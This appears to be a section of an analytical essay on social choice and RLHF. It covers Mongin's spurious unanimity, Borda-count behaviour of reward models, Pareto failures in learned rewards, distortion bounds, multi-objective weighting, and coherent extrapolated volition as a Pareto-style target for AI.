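A group with a single utility function has to trade off the neighbours' utilities at the same rate in rain as in sunshine, so this ratio can't depend on $s$. Since each person's probabilities sum to 1, the ratio can be constant only if their beliefs are identical or one of the weights is zero. With equal weights and the neighbours' beliefs, it would be 9 in rain and 1/9 in sunshine.

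The cake with values of 0, 20 and 30 meets the theorem's conditions, but the first version doesn't because Ben's utility is always 1 minus Ada's. For larger groups, too, the theorem assumes that people's beliefs or utilities are varied enough, and Mongin notes that other solutions may exist when they aren't.

Mongin shows that the conflict disappears if the group's utility can depend on the weather as well as on who gets the cake, because the group can then add up everyone's expected utilities. Critch and Russell's agent works this way, but its beliefs can no longer be inferred from its choices. If it counts Ada's utility 0.9 times and Ben's 0.1 times when it rains, this could reflect a 50% chance of rain and weights of 1.8 and 0.2, or a 25% chance and weights of 3.6 and 0.4. Mongin therefore thinks that this solution gives up Bayesian rationality instead of saving it. This is a serious problem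 for a panel of experts who are supposed to produce a forecast, but an agent that only carries out a contract doesn't need a forecast of its own.

Loosening the assumption that everyone maximises expected utility doesn't necessarily help either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a more general class of preferences.

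### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Many economists would keep the group's single belief and give up the Pareto condition for uncertain plans. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) supports this with a duel between two gentlemen. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and –5 to losing, which is fatal, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both think so, the duel is a Pareto improvement by their own beliefs, yet at least one of them is badly mistaken.

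In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin calls such agreement spurious. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that. The other loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment similarly all back a two-thirds rule, because each group believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

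Mongin argues that anyone who ranks plans on a group's behalf needs reasons, and that under the Pareto principle these can only be the members' own. When the members' reasons contradict each other, their shared preference doesn't support the plan, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

We usually welcome trade between people who differ, but Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) distinguish differences in taste from differences in belief, because beliefs can be wrong and tastes can't. If Ada swaps her apples for Ben's pears because she likes pears and he likes apples, both are still better off after the swap. If they bet on whether it will rain, one of them ends up worse off. The paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposes counting a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under some single belief that they all shared.

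The bet on the cake fails this test. If the chance of rain is $p$, the bet gives Ada an expected utility of $30p$ and Ben $30(1-p)$. No value of $p$ gives both of them more than 20, because Ada needs $p$ above 2/3 and Ben needs it below 1/3.

| Plan | Ada, by her beliefs | Ben, by his beliefs | Total, by any shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Whole cake to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

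An outsider who gives the neighbours equal weight therefore expects the bet to lower the total by 10, whatever the outsider believes about the weather. In the first version of the example, where utility equals the share of the cake, the total is 1 with or without the bet, so it gives the outsider no reason to object to the bet or to call it an improvement.

Small disagreements are enough to produce such bets. Suppose Ada's probability of rain is 0.6, Ben's is 0.55, and both know that a wheel stops on red 87% of the time. Ada then gives rain and red together a probability of 0.522, and Ben gives it 0.4785. If utility equals the share of the cake, both would rather bet the whole cake, with Ada winning if there is rain and red and Ben winning otherwise, than split it evenly. Mongin shows that when events can be divided finely enough, any difference in beliefs produces infinitely many spurious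 agreements.

Mongin also applies the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will make life more convenient and will end the old way of life. One group wants only the convenience and the other wants only the end of the old way of life, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. Mongin would disregard their agreement here too. This seems too strict, because nobody is mistaken and everyone prefers the bridge on balance.

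One can also deny that a bet is an improvement without forbidding it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they aren't arguing against the duel itself. The neighbours may have every right to bet their own cake, but this doesn't oblige someone dividing it on their behalf to set up the bet.

### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the Pareto condition only for lotteries, which they define as plans whose outcomes depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They assume that everyone, including society, maximises expected utility and that events can be divided as finely as we like. The condition then holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of people's utility functions (plus an irrelevant constant) and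 its probabilities are a linear combination of people's probabilities, with coefficients that sum to 1.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines what society believes about everything else. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of 1/2. For any two outcomes A and B, everyone is indifferent between getting A if the event happens and B otherwise, and getting B if it happens and A otherwise. Society must therefore be indifferent too, and if it prefers one of the two outcomes, its own probability for the event must also be 1/2. The rest of the proof extends this to events about which people disagree.

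If the neighbours get equal weight in both beliefs and utilities, society puts the chance of rain at 0.5, adds up their utilities, and prefers the even split by 40 to 30. This restores fixed weights and a single belief, but society then rejects a bet that both neighbours want. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Society could average beliefs with one set of weights and utilities with another, and excluding dictatorship requires further conditions. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also derives separate averaging of beliefs and utilities, but does so by counting agreement only under beliefs that society considers reasonable.

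People who work with a range of probabilities can agree spuriously even when they share the same range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who share a range but still agree on a policy because their tastes and beliefs both differ.

Averaging can also give a badly wrong answer when people have private information. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 1%. Ada and Ben each draw a ball, look at it without showing the other, and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 1%, and any average of their answers is also 1%. But the observer can infer from the answers that both balls were white, so the number is certain to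 be even.

The restricted Pareto condition doesn't prevent this error, because the neighbours agree on the probability. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that geometric averaging, which multiplies people's probabilities before rescaling them, avoids this kind of mistake. In the urn example, Ada and Ben each know that their own ball is white, so the only case they both consider possible is that both balls are white. The geometric average therefore gives that case a probability of 1. The neighbours could also avoid the error by telling each other what they drew.

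### What shared information would settle

If an AI served people's extrapolated goals, their disagreements about facts might disappear, because everyone would know more. In the urn example, sharing information is enough. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. So if extrapolation gave everyone the same information, people with the same starting beliefs would end up in Harsanyi's setting, with fixed weights.

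But people who start from different probabilities may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Ada's odds of rain are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9. If they see a barometer reading that both consider four times as likely before rain as before a dry day, each multiplies their odds by four. Ada's probability rises to about 97% and Ben's to about 31%. Critch and Russell's theorem describes this case, since they assume that people know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own.

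Very strong evidence brings the neighbours' beliefs closer together but doesn't remove every reason to bet. If the evidence favoured rain by 1,000 to 1, both would be more than 99% sure of it. With equal weights and values of 0, 20 and 30, the efficient plan would then split the cake if it rained but still give Ben all of it on a dry day, because he considered a dry day about 80 times as likely as Ada did.

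It also matters whether we set the weights before or after extrapolation. If a plan must be efficient by people's present beliefs, whatever the AI learns while working out their extrapolated goals counts as an observation, and the plan gives less weight to people who were wrong about it. If we set the weights after everyone has the same information, only later observations can shift them, so people's earlier mistakes don't reduce their weights.

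For the disagreements that remain, economists of the *ex post* school would apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and let the planner use a single probability for each event. Mongin objects that they don't explain where this probability should come from. An AI with good forecasts could supply one for tomorrow's weather, but it is harder to justify favoring its starting beliefs over anyone else's on a question that no available evidence can settle.

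Shifting weights avoid that choice, but they can take away nearly all of someone's influence over matters unrelated to the disagreement. After ten rainy days, Ben would have almost no say in what the neighbours plant. That may be acceptable between parties who negotiated the terms and could have walked away, since each wanted the bet, but it is much harder to defend for people who never agreed to one.

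## Weighted rewards in language models trained on several people's preferences

Developers who train language models on human judgments already combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing any weights. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response $y$ a number $r(y)$ that predicts these choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

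$$\sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \quad\text{where}\quad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model has no information about who made each choice. If 70% of the choices favour one response, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether every annotator slightly prefers that response or 70% love it and 30% strongly dislike it. Because each response gets only one number, training has to combine conflicting preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, therefore treat reward learning as a way of aggregating preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to aim for the sum of users' utilities, but pooled comparisons generally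 produce a different result.

### What pooled comparisons maximise

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen response. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from all responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

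The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to $r(y)$ improves the predictions. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, this means that for every $y$

$$\sum_z \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \sum_z P(y \succ z),$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The right side is the Borda score times the number of responses. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone used it for language models.

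Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is the average, over people, of the proportion of responses that each person likes less. So training maximises a sum with equal weights, but it adds up positions in people's rankings instead of their utilities. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2, but most comparisons favour responses that omit them, so the model learns to leave them out.

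The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. No method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a mild preference and an intense one can lead to the same choice.

Ranking positions can also lead to an inefficient policy. Suppose an assistant advises two neighbours, Ada and Ben, who have enough water for only one vegetable bed. It can recommend giving all the water to Ada, giving it all to Ben, sharing it through a sound hose, or sharing it through a leaky one. Both neighbours act as annotators, and each always picks the recommendation that gives them the higher utility.

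| Recommendation | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Share of comparisons won against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All water to Ada | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| All water to Ben | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Share it | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Share it through a leaky hose | 3 | 3 | 33% |

Sharing through the sound hose gets the highest reward, so a model that only maximises the reward always recommends it. This is inefficient ex ante, because sharing lies in a dent in the Pareto frontier and both neighbours would rather toss a coin for all the water. Sharing gets the highest reward only because the options include the leaky hose, which nobody wants. Without it, the other three recommendations tie at 50%.

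Language models often generate near-duplicate responses that differ only in wording. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

Annotators may also gain by lying. If Ada claims to prefer the leaky hose to the sound one, every comparison splits evenly and all four recommendations get the same reward. If the model then recommends each equally often, her expected utility rises from 4 to 4.25. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. For Ada and Ben, this is the coin toss for all the water.

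How developers prepare the data can also change the rule. Many reduce the judgments on each pair of responses to a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

### When the reward contradicts everyone

If the reward model can give each response any number, it at least respects unanimity. When everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one has a higher Borda score and so a higher reward. But a practical reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates the reward from features of the response.

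Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that a trained reward can violate Pareto efficiency. In their model, the reward and each annotator's ranking are both based on linear functions of the responses' features. Training picks the reward's coefficients to minimise a loss, which penalises disagreement with annotators' choices. They proved that for a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there are cases where every annotator prefers one response but the trained reward ranks another higher. This can happen even if the training data contain every annotator's complete ranking.

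Suppose responses differ only in their length and their use of sources. Two annotators prefer longer responses and value a unit of sources four times as much as a unit of length. A third prefers shorter responses and doesn't care about sources. Lengths are relative to response C.

| Response | Length | Sources | Utility for each of the first two | Utility for the third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
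| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | –2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | –1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | –0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | –0.002 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but Bradley–Terry training on all their comparisons gives length a coefficient of about 0.34 and sources about 0.19, so D gets a lower reward than C. The two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly affects the loss. The coefficients mostly reflect the large differences between A, B and the other two, about which the annotators disagree.

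This example is a smaller version of the one in Ge and colleagues' proof. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect vector, but that the theorem holds once the vector is corrected.

The failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, with suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Better data can help more. For linear rewards, they recover unanimity in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often.

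Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Their method ranks responses from the top down. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add the smallest corrections to individual responses that satisfy unanimous and majority preferences. Since only the linear part can score new responses, a second version of their method also penalises mistakes made by the linear part. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's linear reward violated 16.12% fewer of these preferences than a linear reward from ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

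These theorems show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. In many real systems, training adjusts the features along with the reward, and large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the result mainly to systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Unanimity is much more likely there, and a reward that contradicts every principle is harder to excuse.

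### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far RLHF can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which fixes how one person's units compare with another's. In their model, a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $\beta$ means choices follow utilities more reliably. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

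The bounds depend on the quantity

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$. If each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$ when there are many responses. So at $\beta = 5$, no method can promise more than about 39% of the best average utility, even with infinitely many users.

For example, suppose about 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, while the rest have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for every other response. At $\beta = 5$, a preference 100 times as strong shifts the probability of a choice only about 39 times as far from 50%, so the two groups' preferences cancel out and every comparison splits evenly. A has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but the data don't distinguish it from the others.

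| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far the model may change | At most $D^2$, and at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ | $D$ |
| Fixed limit on how far the model may change | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | $D$ |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy (a probability distribution over responses) that does at least as well as any other permitted policy when annotators compare their responses. It doesn't use a reward for each response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings.

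RLHF does badly in the second setting when the comparisons cover the wrong responses. Suppose most comparisons involving A or B are against a third response, C, which the original model almost never produces. Training then fits the comparisons with C closely and may rank A and B in the wrong order. If the trained model must stay close to the original one, it can rarely produce C, so the order of A and B matters most.

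Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. If the comparison data come from the same distribution as the original model's responses, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate. With this version, developers can therefore address the earlier paper's most alarming result by collecting comparisons of responses that the model actually produces. This doesn't remove the loss that occurs under every method when each user provides a single comparison.

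Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions in linear models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. Developers could then maximise any welfare function they choose.

A policy can have high distortion and still be Pareto efficient. In the population above, every response other than A is worse for the small group but better for everyone else, so choosing any of them is efficient. Distortion measures how far a policy is from one particular welfare optimum, the one with equal weights on utilities between 0 and 1.

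### Choosing the weights on purpose

Developers can also keep several rewards separate and decide how to combine them. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward model $i$, they train the language model to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

and repeat the training with different weights to trace a frontier. This is expensive, because each list of weights requires a new training run. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called rewarded soups. They fine-tune one copy of the model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions they want.

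Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF may produce a model that fits the majority's preferences and neglects a minority's. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, estimates a reward for each group of people and maximises the lowest expected reward among the groups. This is a version of the smallest-gain formula, so it can reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. However, it requires the groups' rewards to share a zero point and unit.

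Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with data from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model scores the response that annotators judged more helpful above the other one.

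They also trained models that predict a range of possible utilities for each response, either as a bell curve or as probabilities for fixed values. The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy | Best under some weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% | Yes |
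| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% | Yes |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% | Yes |
| Bell curve, both | 30.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Bell curve, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% | No |
| Fixed values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% | No |
| Fixed values, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% | Yes |

The model trained only on harmlessness data resists nearly all jailbreaks, but it judges helpfulness no better than chance. Training on mixed data gives a compromise. The cautious fixed-value model has about half the mixed model's jailbreak rate, and its accuracy is 2 points lower.

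The last column follows from the two measurements. The fixed-value model without caution is worse than the standard mixed model on both. The two bell-curve models are efficient among the seven, but they lie in dents. For example, using the standard mixed model for half the judgments and the cautious fixed-value model for the other half would give an average jailbreak rate of 19.3% and an accuracy of 67.2%, both better than the cautious bell-curve model's figures. But the differences are only about a point, so they could easily be due to chance.

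Much of the later work looks for better ways to cover the frontier or to avoid setting weights by hand. *SURF* chooses weights that spread the results evenly along the frontier, and lists helpfulness, faithfulness, harmlessness and style among the criteria developers balance. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) starts from existing reward models and searches for a Pareto optimal policy, partly because the choice of weights is "often subjective". But a single efficient policy is still one position on the frontier. If nobody sets the weights, that position depends on details such as the algorithm and the starting point, which are no less arbitrary than weights set by hand.

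### When weights can reach the whole frontier

A language model works like a lottery because it gives each possible response a probability. If it can produce every probability distribution over responses, the set of achievable expected rewards is convex, so every efficient trade-off maximises some weighted sum of those rewards. The same is true if the policy has to stay within a fixed distance of the original model. Developers usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the policies within a given distance form a closed convex set, a fact that Gölz and colleagues use.

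Weights alone can still make it hard to stop at a compromise. Suppose the original model gives responses A and B equally often. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and B scores the reverse. If there is no penalty for changing the model, the best policy always gives A when helpfulness has the larger weight and always gives B when harmlessness does. With the usual penalty, the best policy is

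$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\Big(t \sum_i w_i r_i(y)\Big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, $r_i(y)$ is its reward under reward model $i$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and a larger $t$ means a weaker penalty. If $t = 10$ and the weights sum to 1, helpfulness weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give A a probability of 12%, 50% and 88%. The penalty thus makes the policy change gradually along what would otherwise be a flat stretch. When all the weights are positive, the resulting policy is also efficient among all policies that are no further from the original model.

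Dents can return if the model can't produce every mixture of policies. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the average of two policies, and averaging two networks' parameters generally doesn't average their policies. Always using the most likely response also rules out lotteries. Developers could restore the mixtures by choosing randomly between two models for each conversation. But if one model complies with every risky request and the other refuses every request, the mixture has moderate average scores even though no one receives a moderate response. A single model that answers carefully may be preferable even if its average scores lie in a dent.

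*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss good trade-offs because expected rewards depend on a model's parameters in a highly nonlinear way. But this nonlinearity doesn't by itself create a dent in the set of achievable scores. In the example with A and B, the achievable scores would still lie on a straight line even if the probability of A were a very complicated function of the parameters.

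The paper proposes changing the weights during training. In its experiments, which cover several datasets and model families, this produces policies that Pareto dominate those from fixed weights, and in fewer training steps. This isn't evidence of dents in the Pareto frontier either, because a policy that maximises a sum with positive weights can't be Pareto dominated on the same rewards. The fixed-weight training therefore hadn't reached its maximum, and changing the weights probably helped by making the optimisation faster or more reliable.

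### Scores and people

The axes of these frontiers are usually scores such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not people's utilities. Suppose one response scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another scores 6 and 8. Both are on the score frontier. But if Ada and Ben each care equally about the two scores, both prefer the second response, which totals 14 to the first's 13, so the first is inefficient for them. Conversely, a response that scores lower on both can be efficient for people if someone values its humour, which neither score measures.

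The weights also have a different meaning. A weight on harmlessness determines how much helpfulness to give up for it, not how much Ada counts compared with Ben, so it would have to be chosen even if there were only one user.

Much of the aggregation between people happens earlier, when annotators' comparisons are combined into each score, and this also affects the scores' units. If 90% of annotators consider one response more helpful than another, the Bradley–Terry difference in helpfulness is about 2.2. If 60% consider the second response more harmless, the difference in harmlessness is about 0.4. With equal weights, the first difference counts more than five times as much as the second, even if every annotator thinks the difference in harmlessness matters more. Separate rewards for groups of people, as in MaxMin-RLHF, come closer to a frontier of utilities, but each group's reward still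 pools its members' preferences.

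## Efficiency as a target for humanity's extrapolated goals

Annotators' comparisons reflect what people prefer now, including their mistakes. An AI could instead serve people's extrapolated goals. The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested as the goal for a superintelligent AI.

### Acting where people agree

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Extrapolation corrects mistakes like this, and it also estimates what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his extrapolated self would reject the plan.

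The word "coherent" means that the AI acts on wishes that many extrapolated people share and few strongly oppose. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

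Yudkowsky requires more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely."

Agreement in coherent extrapolated volition depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused preference of 60%. For the two groups to balance exactly, each person in the smaller group has to count six times as much as each person in the larger one. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore also needs a common scale for different people's preferences.

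It is also unclear how much people would agree after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. With much better technology, someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants to maximize satisfied preferences might build very different lives.

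### The case for aiming at the frontier

Even where people disagree, an AI could avoid waste. A *Pareto-style target* requires the AI to bring about some Pareto optimum of people's extrapolated goals, but doesn't specify which one. The case for it has three premises:

1. Each person's extrapolated goals can be written as a utility function.
2. The feasible set is convex.
3. Waste is bad by everyone's lights. If a change serves someone's extrapolated goals better and nobody's worse, any acceptable target favours it.

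The third premise implies that the best feasible outcome under any acceptable target is a Pareto optimum. The other two premises imply that this outcome also maximises some weighted sum. People who disagree about the target would then disagree only about the weights.

The third premise is the most convincing, since nobody whose goals count has a reason to oppose a Pareto improvement. Someone could still reject it by arguing that natural beauty matters even if nobody would care about it after reflection. Allowing lotteries makes the second premise true, but then a single draw might decide the whole future, and the losers would have to live with the result. The first premise is the most doubtful, because some people's goals may not rank every pair of options.

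Even if we accept all three, people can agree that an outcome is wasteful and still disagree about what should replace it. In the quarter disc, where Ada and Ben can reach any nonnegative utilities whose squares sum to at most 1, suppose they start at (0.3, 0.3). Both would gain from moving to (0.90, 0.44) or to (0.44, 0.90), but Ada prefers the first and Ben the second.

So what does it mean to leave the position on the frontier open? There are at least three possibilities:

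- Every good target lies somewhere on the frontier.
- The AI should reach the frontier, and people can settle the position later.
- The AI should reach the frontier, and any point on it will do.

The premises imply that every good target lies on the Pareto frontier. This rules out inefficient outcomes as good targets, but it doesn't imply that an efficient outcome is good, or that it is better than a given inefficient one.

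### Why not just any efficient outcome?

If the AI only has to reach the frontier, it may choose (1, 0), where Ada gets as much as she can and Ben gets nothing. In a larger population, the frontier can include outcomes that serve one person's goals and ignore everyone else's. Requiring positive weights hardly helps, because the outcome can still be arbitrarily close to (1, 0).

The outcome (0.65, 0.65) is inefficient, because the neighbours could have about 0.707 each. But its equal-weight total is 1.3, compared with 1 for (1, 0). The weighted total is higher at (1, 0) only if Ada's weight is more than about 1.86 times Ben's.

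Picking an efficient outcome at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the AI chooses a point uniformly along the arc, each neighbour's expected utility is $2/\pi$, or about 0.637. Both would rather have the inefficient outcome (0.65, 0.65) for certain. So a slightly wasteful AI that treats both neighbours reasonably can be better for both than an AI that wastes nothing but is indifferent between efficient outcomes.

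### Settling the position later

An AI that pursues efficiency can't stay neutral while people debate which efficient outcome they want. Suppose it manages ten fields. Ada wants orchards, Ben wants vegetables, and next year they will decide how many fields each of them gets. Leaving the fields empty until then would waste a harvest, so the AI has to plant something, and whatever it plants helps one of them more than the other. If the feasible set is convex, an efficient plan already reflects some weights on Ada's and Ben's utilities, even if nobody chose those weights.

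The AI can still prefer steps that are easy to undo. Vegetables last a season, while an orchard takes years to grow and is expensive to clear. Planting vegetables everywhere favours Ben for a year, but leaves the neighbours free to agree on any number of orchards afterwards.

Keeping options open may lose some value. By a strict standard this loss is waste, but it can be worth accepting. Suppose a year's delay lowers everything the neighbours can achieve in the quarter disc by 1%. An even outcome then gives each of them 0.700 instead of 0.707. If the AI had rushed to (1, 0), Ben would have got 0.

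Leaving the decision to a debate can also conflict with ex ante efficiency. Suppose the debate is equally likely to end at (0.96, 0.28) and at (0.28, 0.96). Each neighbour then has an expected utility of 0.62, less than the 0.707 each would get if they agreed now on the middle of the arc. As with Nash bargaining after a coin toss, both are worse off because the weights depend on how events turn out.

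The neighbours may still want the debate because they value deciding for themselves or expect to learn something relevant to the right division. But if the debate only makes the result less predictable, both would do better to settle the matter today by choosing weights.

### Choosing a fixed sum in advance

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen argues that the AI should maximise a fixed weighted sum from the start. Mennen replaces Pareto indifference, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, with a condition that may be easier to accept: if every person strictly prefers one option to another, the AI must prefer it too. Mennen also assumes that everyone, including the AI, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that for at least one pair of options, everyone prefers the same one.

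These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Take two other options, C and D, where everyone prefers C to D. Mix A with a small chance of C, and mix B with an equally small chance of D. Everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too. But if the chance is small enough, the AI's preference for B over A outweighs any difference between C and D, so it prefers the second mixture, which is a contradiction. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities.

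Mennen concludes that an AI whose utility function isn't a weighted sum of people's utilities could choose something that everyone opposes. Given the axioms, this is a strong reason not to add a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function. But the argument doesn't determine the weights.

The discussion below the post shows how much this leaves open. Critics of utilitarianism worry about a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more utility from resources than others do that maximising the sum means giving that person nearly everything. One reply was to multiply the monster's utilities by a small coefficient. This works, but somebody has to decide who counts as a monster and how small the coefficient should be.

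### Comparing outcomes with a baseline

A commenter on Mennen's post proposed another requirement, that the AI shouldn't give anyone a lower expected utility than their *baseline*, which is what they would have without the AI. In the commenter's example, one agent has a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same utility function for staples. Without the AI, they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning.

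| Outcome | Paperclip agent | Staple agent | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight (the baseline) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Paperclips for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staples for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coin toss leaves both agents above the baseline, while each certain outcome leaves one of them below it. But, as in Diamond's example, an AI that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can't strictly prefer the toss to both certain outcomes. Another commenter suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI with the winner's goals. The proposer of the baseline objected that such an AI wouldn't embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents would have had to pick the outcome themselves. Such an AI still seems acceptable if the aim is only to carry out a fair agreement.

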